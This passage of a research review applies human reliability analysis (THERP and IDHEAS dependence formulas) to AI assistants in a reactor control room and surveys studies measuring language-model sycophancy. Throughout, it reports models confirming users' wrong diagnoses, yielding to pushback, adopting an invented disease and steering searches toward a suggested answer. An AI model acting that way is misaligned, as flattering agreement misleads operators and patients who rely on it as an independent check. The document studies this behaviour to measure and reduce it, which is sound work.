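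The NRC's newer methods, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS), include some of this in the estimate. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021) explain in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* how to judge whether one failure makes the next more likely. They warn that crews, who usually train together, can fall into groupthink or share an incorrect mental model, which can impair later diagnoses and decisions.

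When a faulty procedure has caused the first failure, the analyst can treat recovery as possible only if the crew has enough time, the procedure contains recovery steps, and somebody outside the crew is available to see the need. One such person is the shift technical advisor, whom American plants keep on hand as a source of expertise. If the crew has no way to recover and both actions depend on the same faulty procedure, the analyst treats the second failure as certain.

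Kichline and colleagues also say that a relevant success between two failures breaks the connection between them. At Three Mile Island, after the crew cut back injection, Craig Faust found the closed valves on the steam generators' water supply and opened them. This did not change the crew's belief that the reactor had too much water. But Faust belonged to the same crew and acted within minutes on a related system, and under the guidance those features usually make an action relevant. An analyst who considered only those features would conclude that the crew's next decision was unconnected to the earlier failure. The guidance excludes successes that would not help to break an incorrect mental model, but applying that exclusion requires knowing what the crew believes.

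### Dependence

Suppose a crew makes a wrong diagnosis with probability 0.01, and a checker misses the error with probability 0.1. If the checker works independently, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so the check cuts the risk tenfold. The check cuts the risk by less if the crew's failure makes the checker's more likely, which analysts call dependence.

THERP has five levels of dependence, each with its own formula. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five are cases of one expression. Let k be the chance that an independent checker misses the error, and let a be the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. Then

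P(checker misses, given that the crew is wrong) = a + (1 − a) × k

It is as if the checker copied the crew's mistake a fraction a of the time and worked independently otherwise. With k = 0.1, the five levels give these results:

| Dependence | a | THERP's formula | Checker misses | Crew and checker both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | k | 0.100 | 0.0010 |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19k)/20 | 0.145 | 0.0015 |
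| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6k)/7 | 0.229 | 0.0023 |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + k)/2 | 0.550 | 0.0055 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.0100 |

Under high dependence the check removes less than half the risk, and under complete dependence it removes none. A more skilled checker barely helps. Under high dependence, a checker who would miss one error in ten when working independently leaves a joint failure probability of 0.0055, and one who would miss only one in a thousand still leaves about 0.0050. A more knowledgeable assistant would likewise be of little use as a check if it kept adopting the operator's premise.

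The values of a are less well supported than the algebra. THERP's developers assigned them without a documented technical basis and recommended revising them when data became available, but according to Yang and Park, analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. Yang and Park made a preliminary attempt to measure a by having student operators start up a simulated reactor. They used students because professionals rarely made mistakes on such a simple simulator. In one pair of steps, five of 15 students failed the earlier step and one of those five also failed the later one, which gives a value for a of about 0.2. In another pair, two students failed the earlier step and both also failed the later one, which gives a value of 1.

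All eight pairs that Yang and Park list are above THERP's moderate level. However, each estimate depends on one or two students who failed twice, and a pair in which nobody failed twice would have scored zero. Yang and Park also took k from another method rather than measuring it. The steps were routine start-up tasks, so the results are weak evidence of how a second person checks a diagnosis.

IDHEAS has a different way of arriving at the number. For a quick estimate, the analyst identifies specific ways in which the first failure changes the situation for the second, such as a shared mental model or lost time, and gives each a value P<sub>d</sub>. If P₂ is the chance of the second failure on its own, the adjusted chance is

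1 − (1 − P₂) × (1 − P<sub>d1</sub>) × (1 − P<sub>d2</sub>) × …

With only one such change, this expression has the same form as THERP's, with P<sub>d</sub> in place of a and P₂ in place of k. It improves on THERP by requiring the analyst to explain why the two failures occur together.

### An assistant that has been told the hypothesis

An operator who asks why the transmitter is reading low again is suggesting an answer to the checker. In the worked example, this leading question could move the assistant from the top of the table toward the bottom. The numbers illustrate the structure of the problem and are not estimates for any model.

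However, THERP's formulas can't represent an assistant making fixation worse. Even under complete dependence, the joint probability is 0.01, the same as with no checker. The assistant's agreement does harm only if it also weakens some other means of recovery.

Suppose that without an assistant, everything else that might correct the crew, such as later readings or the shift technical advisor, fails with probability 0.2. The chance of an uncorrected wrong diagnosis is then 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. Now suppose the crew has an assistant that misses the error with probability 0.55, as under high dependence, and that they always listen when it disagrees. If its agreement has no effect on the other checks, the chance falls to 0.01 × 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.0011, so even this rather sycophantic assistant helps. But if its agreement makes the crew so sure that the other checks fail half the time, the chance is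 0.01 × 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.00275, which is worse than having no assistant.

With those figures, the assistant does more good than harm only if it agrees with fewer than 40 percent of the crew's wrong diagnoses, because 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The threshold would be lower if crews sometimes ignored its objections. Whether an assistant deepens fixation therefore depends both on how often it agrees with a wrong diagnosis and on how much less people check elsewhere when it does.

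A language-model assistant without a connection to the plant's instruments could be more dependent on the operator than a human checker would be. A colleague who has heard the operator's theory can still walk over to the panel and read the motor current. The assistant receives only what the operator types, and a fixated operator may leave out the reading that matters.

An assistant's errors could also depend less on the operator's than a colleague's would. Kichline and colleagues list fatigue, stress and time pressure among the ways one failure leads the same people into another, and the NRC team mentions the wish to save face. An assistant doesn't get tired over a long night. The operator can also open a new conversation and give the assistant only the readings, whereas a colleague who has heard the operator's theory can't forget it. This removes the operator's hypothesis from the question,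 but the same model may repeat its own mistakes, so it isn't a second independent checker.

Another difference is that researchers can measure an assistant's dependence much more easily than a person's. They can give a model the same faults with a neutral question and with a leading one, and count how often it misses the true cause. If n is the share of errors it misses with neutral wording and l is the share it misses with leading wording, rearranging THERP's expression gives

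a = (l − n) / (1 − n)

A model that missed 10 of 100 faults when asked neutrally and 55 when asked with the operator's wrong hypothesis would score 0.5, which corresponds to high dependence in THERP. This score isolates the effect of the wording, but the operator and the assistant can also fail together for other reasons. If the model reads a maintenance log that includes last month's transmitter failure, the same true record may mislead both of them, and asking neutrally will not prevent that.

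## When and how often do language models confirm a wrong diagnosis?

Researchers have compared neutral and leading questions on trivia, probability puzzles and medical cases, though apparently not on faults in a plant. Models went along with a user's mistake anywhere from well under 1% to 71% of the time. Models differ, but the tests also differ in how they present the mistake and in which replies they count as agreement.

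### Why models agree

The usual explanation is the training on human ratings described earlier, and *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) cites a study by Sharma and colleagues which found that people's preferences could favour agreement over truth. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) provides more direct evidence from four open models whose developers publish copies from different stages of training. Parikh asked each copy about everyday choices, such as what to name a cat, and compared how often it said yes to "Is Willow the better choice?" with and without the sentence "I've settled on Willow" in front. Later training increased the effect of that sentence in all four models. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the sentence already added 19 points to the rate of agreement just before a stage that trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and it added 42 points just after.

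A model may also treat a request for help as a request for confirmation. An operator who types "Is it the transmitter?" wants to know what is wrong with the pump, but people often use such questions to have a belief confirmed. Parikh cites research on conversation in which people normally reply to an assessment by agreeing. Models learn from human writing, so they may have picked up the same convention. This can't be the whole explanation, because many recent models agree less often when a user openly seeks confirmation, as in "Willow is the better choice, right?"

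Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied how a user's stated opinion affects the internal activity of three small open models. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each with components called attention heads that copy information between word positions. The researchers used four-choice science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user added a sentence such as "I believe the answer is (B)". They then reran each question with the opinion included, replaced the activity at one layer with the activity from the run without the opinion, and recorded which layers restored the correct answer.

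By about layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, a small set of early attention heads had moved the user's opinion to the position where the answer would form. The answer began to form only at about layer 17. When the researchers disabled those heads, most of the sycophantic agreement disappeared, while accuracy on neutral questions barely changed. In the other two models, more heads carried the opinion. In all three, the opinion seems to bias the answer as it forms. There is no sign that the model first finds the right answer and then changes it to match the user's opinion.

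The question "Are you sure?", which names no alternative, worked through different attention heads that suppressed the model's original answer and promoted another. Leading questions and pushback therefore probably exploit separate weaknesses, and fixing one might not fix the other. These models are much smaller than the leading ones, and Chen and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which the model gave in, so their results concern how models come to agree, not how often they do.

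Models also tend to test their own ideas as Wason's students did. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, turned the 2-4-6 task into a game for eleven models, some of which wrote out their reasoning before answering. In each of 80 games, a model saw three numbers that fitted a hidden rule. It then had up to 45 rounds in which to guess the rule, propose three more numbers and learn whether they fitted. The models found the rule in 6% to 73% of games.

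All eleven models proposed more tests that fitted their current guess than tests that violated it. The ratio of violating to fitting tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, well below the 1.79 for the students who succeeded in Wason's study. Models with higher ratios generally succeeded more often, but letting Qwen3-32B reason first raised its success rate from 33% to 41% even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Jhaveri and colleagues mostly used broad hidden rules, for which tests that fit the current guess work badly.

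Nobody suggested a rule to the models in this game, so the result isn't sycophancy. But the two tendencies could combine. An assistant that accepts the transmitter diagnosis and can search the plant's records may then search them for transmitter trouble.

### Four ways to put a wrong diagnosis to a model

Studies of sycophancy often lump together messages that work differently. Here is how each might look at the pump:

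| Trigger | What the operator types |
|---|---|
| Presupposed cause | "Why is the flow transmitter reading low again?" |
| Tentative belief | "I think it's the transmitter, but I'm not sure. Can you check?" |
| Tag question | "It's the transmitter, right?" |
| Pushback | "I don't think so. Are you sure?", after the assistant has named the strainer |

**Presupposed cause.** *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) measures models' accuracy on factual claims when questions take the claim for granted to different degrees, from level 0 to level 4. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, at its medium reasoning setting, fell from 70.6% accuracy at level 0 to 54.5% at level 4. Qwen 3 32B with reasoning fell only from 72.2% to 69.0%. These figures include true claims, for which agreeing with the user is correct, so accuracy probably fell more steeply on false claims alone.

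Presuppositions are hard to score because a reply can accept one without mentioning it. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses a second model to judge replies. A reply passes if it challenges the false assumption, even implicitly, and fails if it treats the assumption as true, as the invented reply about plugged sensing lines does.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, put 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real web searches to three Chinese models, which could answer yes, no or uncertain. They then repeated each question with a tentative statement of belief, such as "I believe the answer is Yes". When the stated belief was wrong and reasoning was off, DeepSeek-V3.2 changed 12.1% of its correct answers to wrong ones and another 18.4% to "uncertain". Yet the overall share of correct answers fell by at most 5.2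 percentage points for any model. Many other answers must have become correct, so some of the changes probably reflected instability rather than deference to the user.

Models were much more likely to adopt the user's wrong answer when their own answer began as uncertain. With reasoning on, Qwen did so for 56.1% of its uncertain answers. Reasoning made correct answers less likely to become uncertain in all three models, but it made uncertain answers more likely to become wrong.

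Parikh tested 106 models on 20 personal decisions, such as which job to take or what to name a cat, and allowed only yes or no answers. Each model was asked neutral questions, questions with a confident tag ("Willow is the better choice, right?") and questions with a tentative tag ("Willow is the better choice, maybe?"). Parikh asked about both options in every decision so that a model's own preference would cancel out. On average, models said yes to 48% of neutral questions, 41% of those ending in "right?" and 68% of those ending in "maybe?". The tentative tag drew more agreement than the confident one in 103 of the 106 models. Part of that gap may come from models interpreting "maybe?" as asking whether the option might be better.

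Older models tended to agree more often after "right?" than after a neutral question, and newer models less often. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered yes 4 points more often, and the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol 28 points less often. But this pattern depends on which neutral question is used. When Parikh used "Should I go with Willow?" as the comparison, both older and newer models agreed less often after "right?".

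Newer models' resistance to leading questions depends on how the user phrases them. When the user wrote "I've settled on Willow" and then asked whether it was the better choice, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less after "right?" and 48 points more after "I've settled on". A model might therefore offer some resistance to an operator who types "It's the transmitter, right?", but very little to one who says they have settled on a diagnosis and then asks for a view.

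Applying that to faults is a guess, because the test covered topics such as cats and careers, and its decisions had no correct answers. None of the extra "yes" answers was therefore a factual error, and Parikh could not tell a "no" from a refusal to choose. With a fault, the readings could push the model in the opposite direction. The effect of the user's confidence is also unsettled. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) varies statements from "I think maybe" to "I'm certain". Parikh cites work in which models shifted further as the user sounded more committed, but the two tags gave the opposite result.

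### Pushback and medical diagnosis

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine models respond to pushback, using 1,391 medical cases rewritten as patients describing their own symptoms. Each model first ranked its five most likely diagnoses. Another model, playing the patient, then argued for a particular condition over three turns without adding any symptoms. The condition could be the correct one, a close but wrong alternative, an unrelated disease, a problem in an unrelated organ, or a disease that did not exist.

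When the patient insisted on a close but wrong diagnosis, the models moved it to the top of their list in 32.1% of conversations on average. The rate was 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the free models behind the two most widely used chat assistants. Across close, unrelated and invented diseases, the models' average rate was 23.2%. Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted an invented disease, while Google's Gemma-3-27B adopted one half the time. In one case, a man who had made glass for 20 years described a chest scan typical of silicosis, a lung disease caused by dust. Gemma diagnosed silicosis with its highest confidence rating. The patient replied that this would destroy his life and asked whether it could be "Vorliera syndrome", a name the researchers had made up. Gemma then moved that to the top of its list.

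How often models came to agree with the patient depended heavily on how the patient argued. Models came to agree with patients who claimed to have a rare disease that doctors kept dismissing in 43.0% of conversations on average, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 71.1%. The averages were between 12.6% and 21.9% for anxious patients, patients avoiding a frightening diagnosis and patients citing another AI.

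A model can also abandon its diagnosis without adopting the patient's. In conversations about a close but wrong alternative, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis 41.5% of the time and moved to a third condition about a quarter of the time. When patients expressed only vague doubt and named no disease, the leading diagnosis changed in 65.0% of conversations, more often than with most patients who argued for a disease. Only a small part of this is drift, since Claude Sonnet 5 changed its diagnosis in 48% of conversations with a doubtful patient but in 8% of those with a patient who accepted the diagnosis and asked practical questions.

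The two outcomes would affect a fixated crew differently. If the assistant adopts the transmitter diagnosis, it confirms the crew's theory. If it switches from the strainer to another wrong diagnosis, such as a worn impeller, it doesn't confirm the theory and might prompt someone to check the pump. But it no longer gives the right diagnosis, and a crew that sees it change its answer after every objection has little reason to trust it when it disagrees.

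Pushback from patients who were right moved models from a wrong diagnosis to the correct one in 6.7% to 51.9% of conversations, depending on the model. When the patient was wrong, this happened in 0.9% of conversations. Most models also adopted correct beliefs more often than incorrect ones, so they were not simply agreeing with the patient.

Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, found far lower rates. They took 500 health questions with known answers, wrote a plausible false claim for each, and ran 1.2 million trials on five open models. In half the trials, the user stated the claim in the first message and asked whether it was correct. In the rest, the user raised it as a challenge after the model had answered. The models endorsed the false claim in 2.53% of trials when it was in the first message, and gave in 6.99% of the time when challenged after a correct first answer.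 Ping and colleagues note that an earlier benchmark, SycEval, found the opposite order on questions from the same collection, so it remains unsettled whether pushback sways models more than a claim made at the outset.

Their category for symptoms and diagnosis had a rate of 5.50% over both kinds of trial, but it includes questions that a model can answer from textbook knowledge without making a diagnosis, such as what the symptoms of a named disease are. Questions about how common diseases are and who gets them had the highest rate, 16.59%.

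Sycophancy varied more between questions than between models. When the claim came in the first message, a question one standard deviation more vulnerable than average had about 67 times the odds of a sycophantic answer, while a model one standard deviation worse than average had 3.2 times the odds. A good average score is therefore weak evidence of how an assistant will handle a particular fault, since it could resist wrong diagnoses of most faults and still agree with one about that fault.

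Models agreed more often with users who claimed expertise. The odds of agreement were 1.83 times as high for a self-described physician as for a layperson when the claim was in the first message, and 2.62 times as high when it was a challenge. Operators are experts and will write as experts. Putting the verified answer in the model's instructions reduced agreement, especially with claims in the first message, but models given the answer still agreed with 6.30% of challenges.

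Invented studies and guidelines raised agreement from 1.99% to as much as 3.08% when users included them with the first question, but lowered it from 8.69% to as little as 5.67% when users included them in a challenge. Two of the models produced written reasoning that researchers could analyse, and in challenges it contained more sentences examining the user's evidence. When more than 40% of the sentences reviewed the model's own earlier answer instead, the model switched to agreeing with the user about 77% of the time. This is only a correlation, and written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Unlike this invented evidence, an operator's evidence would usually be genuine, such as last month's transmitter failure.

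### Assistants that can search

An assistant connected to maintenance logs and manuals could in principle find out that the operator is wrong. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested whether models do this. They wrote 200 small collections of documents about fictional people and events, each with equal support for a right and a wrong answer. Models could search or open a document up to eight times in total before answering. In some runs the user named the wrong answer, added "I'm not sure" and asked the model to check.

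Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 were about as accurate with the wrong suggestion as without it. The wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 15.2 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, about 21 each for GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5, 34.0 for Qwen3-Next, 42.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.5 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Correct suggestions generally improved accuracy.

Xiao and Yu also recorded where each search went wrong. GPT-5.6 Luna often failed to find the documents that supported the right answer, and it found one 55.5 percentage points less often after the user suggested a wrong answer. One reason may be that it typed the suggested name into a keyword search, which returned documents containing that name. An assistant could run into the same problem if it searched a maintenance log for "flow transmitter" after an operator wrongly blamed that part. Qwen3-Next usually found the right documents but opened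 them less often after a wrong suggestion. In the runs where MiniMax opened them, it still gave the user's wrong answer about 45% of the time. Xiao and Yu caution that deference to the user, trust in the user and a bias toward confirming any hypothesis would each produce these results.

Models could also get stuck without any suggestion from the user. In a separate test, Xiao and Yu started each model with a record of ten search steps that had led nowhere, or with an equally long record of irrelevant steps. Qwen3-Next found the productive line of search in 87% of runs after the irrelevant record and 23.5% after the dead end. Seven other models showed smaller drops, between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points, and one showed none. Whether the record described the work as the model's own or somebody else's made no detectable difference. A long conversation about flushing sensing lines might therefore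 keep some assistants focused on the sensing lines even after the operator begins to doubt that they are the problem.

Nearly every model also gave the wrong answer more often when the search results listed a document supporting it before one supporting the right answer than when the order was reversed. A log may well list its most recent entry first, and at the pump that entry is the transmitter failure.

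### Why the rates differ

| Test | When the wrong idea arrives | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ping and colleagues | In the first message | Wrong answers that match the claim | 2.5% |
| Ping and colleagues | After a correct answer | Shifts toward the claim | 7.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | In the first message | Correct answers that turn wrong | Up to 12.1% |
| Manoranjan and colleagues | After a first diagnosis, for three turns | The claim becoming the leading diagnosis | 32.1% |
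| Xiao and Yu | In the first message, before a search | Loss of accuracy | None to 43.5 points |

The number of turns explains only part of the difference between the two studies' rates. For every model except Gemma, at least 70% of the changes that Manoranjan and colleagues saw by the third turn had already happened at the first objection. A single objection would still have produced rates well above the 7.0% that Ping and colleagues found.

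The difficulty of the questions probably matters more. The models in Ping and colleagues' study answered 90% of the health questions correctly before any challenge. In Manoranjan and colleagues' easier set of cases, the best model initially ranked the correct diagnosis first only 60.3% of the time. Liu and colleagues' results on uncertain answers suggest that a model with an uncertain answer has less basis for rejecting the user's. A plant fault with incomplete readings is more like a hard medical case than a textbook question.

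Language models also give in more to plausible mistakes than to silly ones, and experienced operators' mistakes are mostly plausible. Eight of the nine models tested by Manoranjan and colleagues gave in more to a close alternative than to an invented disease. *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) added a wrong "My take" to probability problems. A bare wrong answer reduced accuracy by 11% of its starting value, one with a flawed justification written by the researchers reduced it by 7%, and a more convincing wrong solution produced by another model reduced it by 34%.

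Some of the remaining difference comes from how the studies score answers. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) first counts any change of answer under pressure as yielding, then separates models that had the right answer from models that never had it. Ping and colleagues excluded challenges to answers that were already wrong. Manoranjan and colleagues counted a switch to the patient's belief whether or not the original diagnosis was correct, so their 32.1% includes some cases in which the model replaced one wrong diagnosis with another.

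The operator at the pump sends one message that assumes the wrong cause. Ping and colleagues' first-message trials also introduce the wrong claim at the start, and they have the lowest rates, but their users ended by asking whether the claim was correct. An operator who writes "Why is the transmitter reading low again?" doesn't ask the model to check anything. The trial questions were also easier, so 2.5% looks too low for a control room. The presupposition tests are closest to the operator's wording, and Xiao and Yu's test is closest to an assistant with access to plant records. Manoranjan and colleagues' test resembles what would happen next if the assistant named the strainer and a fixated operator objected. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* is closest in subject, since it tests technical diagnosis with misleading user hypotheses and treats the user's explanation as "a candidate cause to investigate".

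For some of these results, the earlier formula a = (l − n) / (1 − n) gives an estimate of the assistant's dependence. Because 1 − n is never more than 1, a is at least as large as the loss of accuracy, l − n. In Xiao and Yu's test, a was therefore at least 0.43 for GPT-5.6 Luna, close to THERP's high dependence of 0.5, and at least 0.15 for Claude Haiku 4.5, about moderate dependence. It was about zero for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. On Manoranjan and colleagues' easier cases, accuracy before and after three turns of pushback gives an a of about 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 5, 0.28 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.8 for Gemma-3-27B.

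A model that ranks well on one test may rank poorly on another. GPT-5.6 Luna adopted patients' wrong beliefs less often than most of the models Manoranjan and colleagues tested, but it lost the most accuracy of any model when a user gave it a wrong idea and asked it to search.

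## What does an assistant's agreement do to the person who asked?

A model's agreement with a wrong diagnosis matters only if it changes what the operator believes or does. Some change is reasonable, because agreement from a source that is usually right is evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives how much the operator's confidence should change.

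### How much agreement should count

Suppose an operator is 60% sure that the flow transmitter is bad. The assistant agrees 95% of the time when the operator is right and 30% of the time when the operator is wrong, which is close to the 32.1% that Manoranjan and colleagues measured for plausible wrong diagnoses. If the assistant agrees, the chance that the operator is right becomes

(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.30) = 0.57 / 0.69 ≈ 0.83

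In 100 conversations like this one, the operator is right 60 times, and the assistant agrees in 57 of them. The operator is wrong 40 times, and the assistant agrees in 12. So 57 of the 69 agreements (83%) are correct. When the assistant disagrees, the operator's confidence in the diagnosis should drop to about 10%, since the operator is right in only 3 of those 31 cases. An assistant with these error rates is worth asking, provided the operator knows them.

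If the operator thinks the assistant agrees with only 5% of wrong diagnoses, the same "yes" raises their confidence to 0.57 / 0.59, or about 97%. They expect to be wrong in 3 out of 100 such cases but will be wrong in 17. If the assistant instead agreed with 95% of diagnoses whether they were right or wrong, its agreement would provide no information, and the operator's confidence should stay at 60%.

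People can easily underestimate how often an assistant wrongly agrees. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, point out that a clinician's own ideas can reappear in a model's answer looking like independent analysis, even when the model is instructed to do its own analysis. They simulated the clinicians, so they did not measure how real clinicians would respond.

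An unsure operator might ask again. If the second answer were independent of the first, a second "yes" should raise the operator's confidence from 83% to 94%. But the same model, given the same leading question, will probably give the same answer whether or not it is right. If it repeats a correct agreement 99% of the time and a wrong one 95% of the time, the second "yes" should raise the operator's confidence only from 82.6% to 83.2%. People don't seem to discount repetition this heavily. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which people put confidence in opinions that merely duplicated each other and discounted independent opinions that conflicted.

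### When the assistant chooses the evidence

Assistants usually do more than agree, and Batista and Griffiths analyse what happens when a chatbot also supplies examples. In their analysis, a person sees some initial evidence, settles on a hypothesis and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot ignores the hypothesis and draws its examples from the world as it is. As the examples accumulate, a person who updates as a Bayesian comes to favour the hypothesis that best predicts them, which will be the true one if the person has thought of it.

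A sycophantic chatbot supplies the examples one would expect to see if the person's hypothesis were true. Someone who takes them for independent evidence will grow more confident in the hypothesis as the examples accumulate. But the examples depend only on what the person said, so they carry no new information about the world. This can happen even to a careful, unbiased person if they are mistaken about where the examples come from.

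Batista and Griffiths prove that such a chatbot leaves people's beliefs unchanged on average, assuming that people state each hypothesis with a probability equal to their confidence in it. Take 100 operators who are each 60% sure of the transmitter and 40% sure of the strainer, so that 60 name the transmitter and 40 name the strainer. Suppose a piece of evidence points to the true cause 80% of the time. A sycophantic assistant gives evidence for the transmitter to 80% of those who named it and to 20% of those who named the strainer, 56 operators in all. Their confidence in the transmitter rises to 86%, while that of the other 44 falls to 27%. The average is still 60%, whichever part failed. If the strainer was clogged, an unbiased assistant reporting evidence from the plant would have lowered the average to 39%.

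An operator who keeps naming the transmitter does worse than this average. After five replies, four pointing to the transmitter and one to the strainer, that operator would be 99% sure it was the transmitter. The assumption about how people state their hypotheses also makes the chatbot look less harmful. An operator who is 60% sure of the transmitter will probably name it every time. If all 100 did so, their average confidence in it would rise to 74% after one reply, again whichever part had failed.

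Two possible remedies are to restrict the assistant to true statements and to warn the operator. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated both in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. The simulated user starts undecided between a truth and a falsehood and talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds. In each round, the user states an opinion and the chatbot replies with one of two facts, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. They varied how often the chatbot chose its reply to please the user, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood.

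This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations with one that was always sycophantic and could invent facts. Restricting the sycophantic chatbot to true facts reduced the rate, though not to the impartial chatbot's level, because it could still choose which facts to mention. Telling the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped, but the user still did worse than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the user tended to notice the sycophancy. Informed users were more vulnerable to selected facts than to invented ones, probably because selection is harder to detect.

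The invented reply about plugged sensing lines is a selected truth of this kind. But the simulated user learns about the world only through the chatbot, while an operator also has a panel full of instruments. The simulation therefore best describes an operator who has stopped looking at the instruments.

### Confidence and discovery in a number game

Batista and Griffiths tested their argument on 557 people online, using a version of Wason's number task run by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The first sequence was 2, 4, 6, and the hidden rule was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, people stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct, and the chatbot supplied the next sequence. Unlike Wason's students, they did not propose sequences themselves, so the chatbot controlled what evidence they saw. Each person used a chatbot that had been given one of five sets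 of instructions.

| Condition | The chatbot's instructions | People who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Give sequences of even numbers from a fixed list | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Give even numbers that break the person's stated rule | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Validate the person's thinking enthusiastically | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Give even numbers that fit the person's stated rule | 8.4% |
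| Default | Run the task, with no guidance on choosing sequences | 5.9% |

Between the first and third rounds, average confidence rose by 9.5 points with confirming sequences and 5.4 points with the default chatbot. It fell by 20.6 points with disconfirming sequences and 56.8 points with random ones. The default chatbot had no instruction to agree with users, yet they became slightly more confident and were the least likely to be right.

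The comparison between the default chatbot and random sequences is the firmest result. The difference in discovery between confirming and disconfirming sequences was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that evidence chosen to fit a guess is worse for discovery than evidence chosen to refute it. Disconfirming sequences may have helped little because each targeted a single guess. For example, 2, 8, 14 refutes "rises by two" but still fits "rises by equal steps", so a person could move from one narrow rule to another.

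People also dropped out unevenly. In the random condition, 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming condition. Frustrated people may have left, which would make the random condition look better than it was. But this can't explain the main gap, because even if a sixth of that group had left and all of them would have failed, its discovery rate would still have been around 25%.

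The experiment has other limits as evidence about fixation. The default chatbot did worse than unbiased evidence, but every participant had a chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show whether the default one did worse than none. Participants also rated their confidence in whatever rule they held at the time, so a rise between the start and the end doesn't mean that they kept the same wrong rule. The task was abstract, took about five minutes and had nothing at stake.

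### What people do after agreement and after contradiction

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues studied confidence in a particular diagnosis. They gave 81 people eight short patient descriptions each. For each description, participants chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a spoken recommendation that they believed came from an AI, and chose and rated again. The recommendation agreed with their first choice half the time.

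People changed their diagnosis in 4 of 324 trials (1.2%) after the assistant agreed with them, and in 148 of 324 (45.7%) after it contradicted them. Agreement raised their confidence by 0.96 points, while contradiction lowered it by only 0.09 on average. The average drop was small because people who kept their diagnosis lost 0.36 points, while those who switched were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one. People took 2.7 seconds to make their final choice after agreement and 6.0 seconds after contradiction.

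The 1.2% is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants received no new symptoms and heard advice in every trial, so perhaps almost nobody would have changed their mind without it. The rise in confidence is more informative. In the worked example, disagreement should lower an operator's confidence by 50 points and agreement should raise it by 23. Here, participants who kept their diagnosis after the AI contradicted it lost less than half as much confidence as others gained from agreement. Those who kept their diagnosis probably trusted the AI least, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people give too much weight to agreement or too little to disagreement.

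The experiment says nothing about performance. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, and they did not score any diagnosis as correct.

Agreement can also make people think better of the source. Batista and Griffiths cite a study by Rathje and colleagues in which brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and people rated its replies as higher in quality. They also cite Cheng and colleagues, who found that sycophantic replies about personal conflicts left people more convinced they were in the right. Those people trusted the sycophantic models more and considered them less biased. An operator who reacts this way would underestimate how often the assistant wrongly agrees, and then give even more weight to its next agreement.

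### Debugging with a chatbot built to agree

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) measured performance on a task that resembles finding a fault. Twenty-four undergraduates who knew only the basics of machine learning tried to repair two machine-learning programs, one with the help of a sycophantic chatbot and the other with a more corrective chatbot. Each program sorted cases into two groups, such as high and low earners, and contained four planted mistakes. The students wrote down their guesses about what was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes with the chatbot.

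Both chatbots used GPT-4.1, and both received a list of the student's likely misconceptions from another model that had access to the solutions. The researchers instructed one chatbot to be sycophantic and gave the corrective one no further instructions. They scored the repaired programs from 0% (the program as students received it) to 100% (all four mistakes fixed). Students improved their programs by an average of 49.3% with the corrective chatbot and 4.8% with the sycophantic one. The 4.8% improvement was not significantly different from zero.

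Bo and colleagues classed 47.4% of interactions with the sycophantic chatbot as unhelpful over-reliance, compared with 3% for the other chatbot. The students asked both chatbots similar proportions of misconceived questions and relied on both about equally often, so the difference came from the replies.

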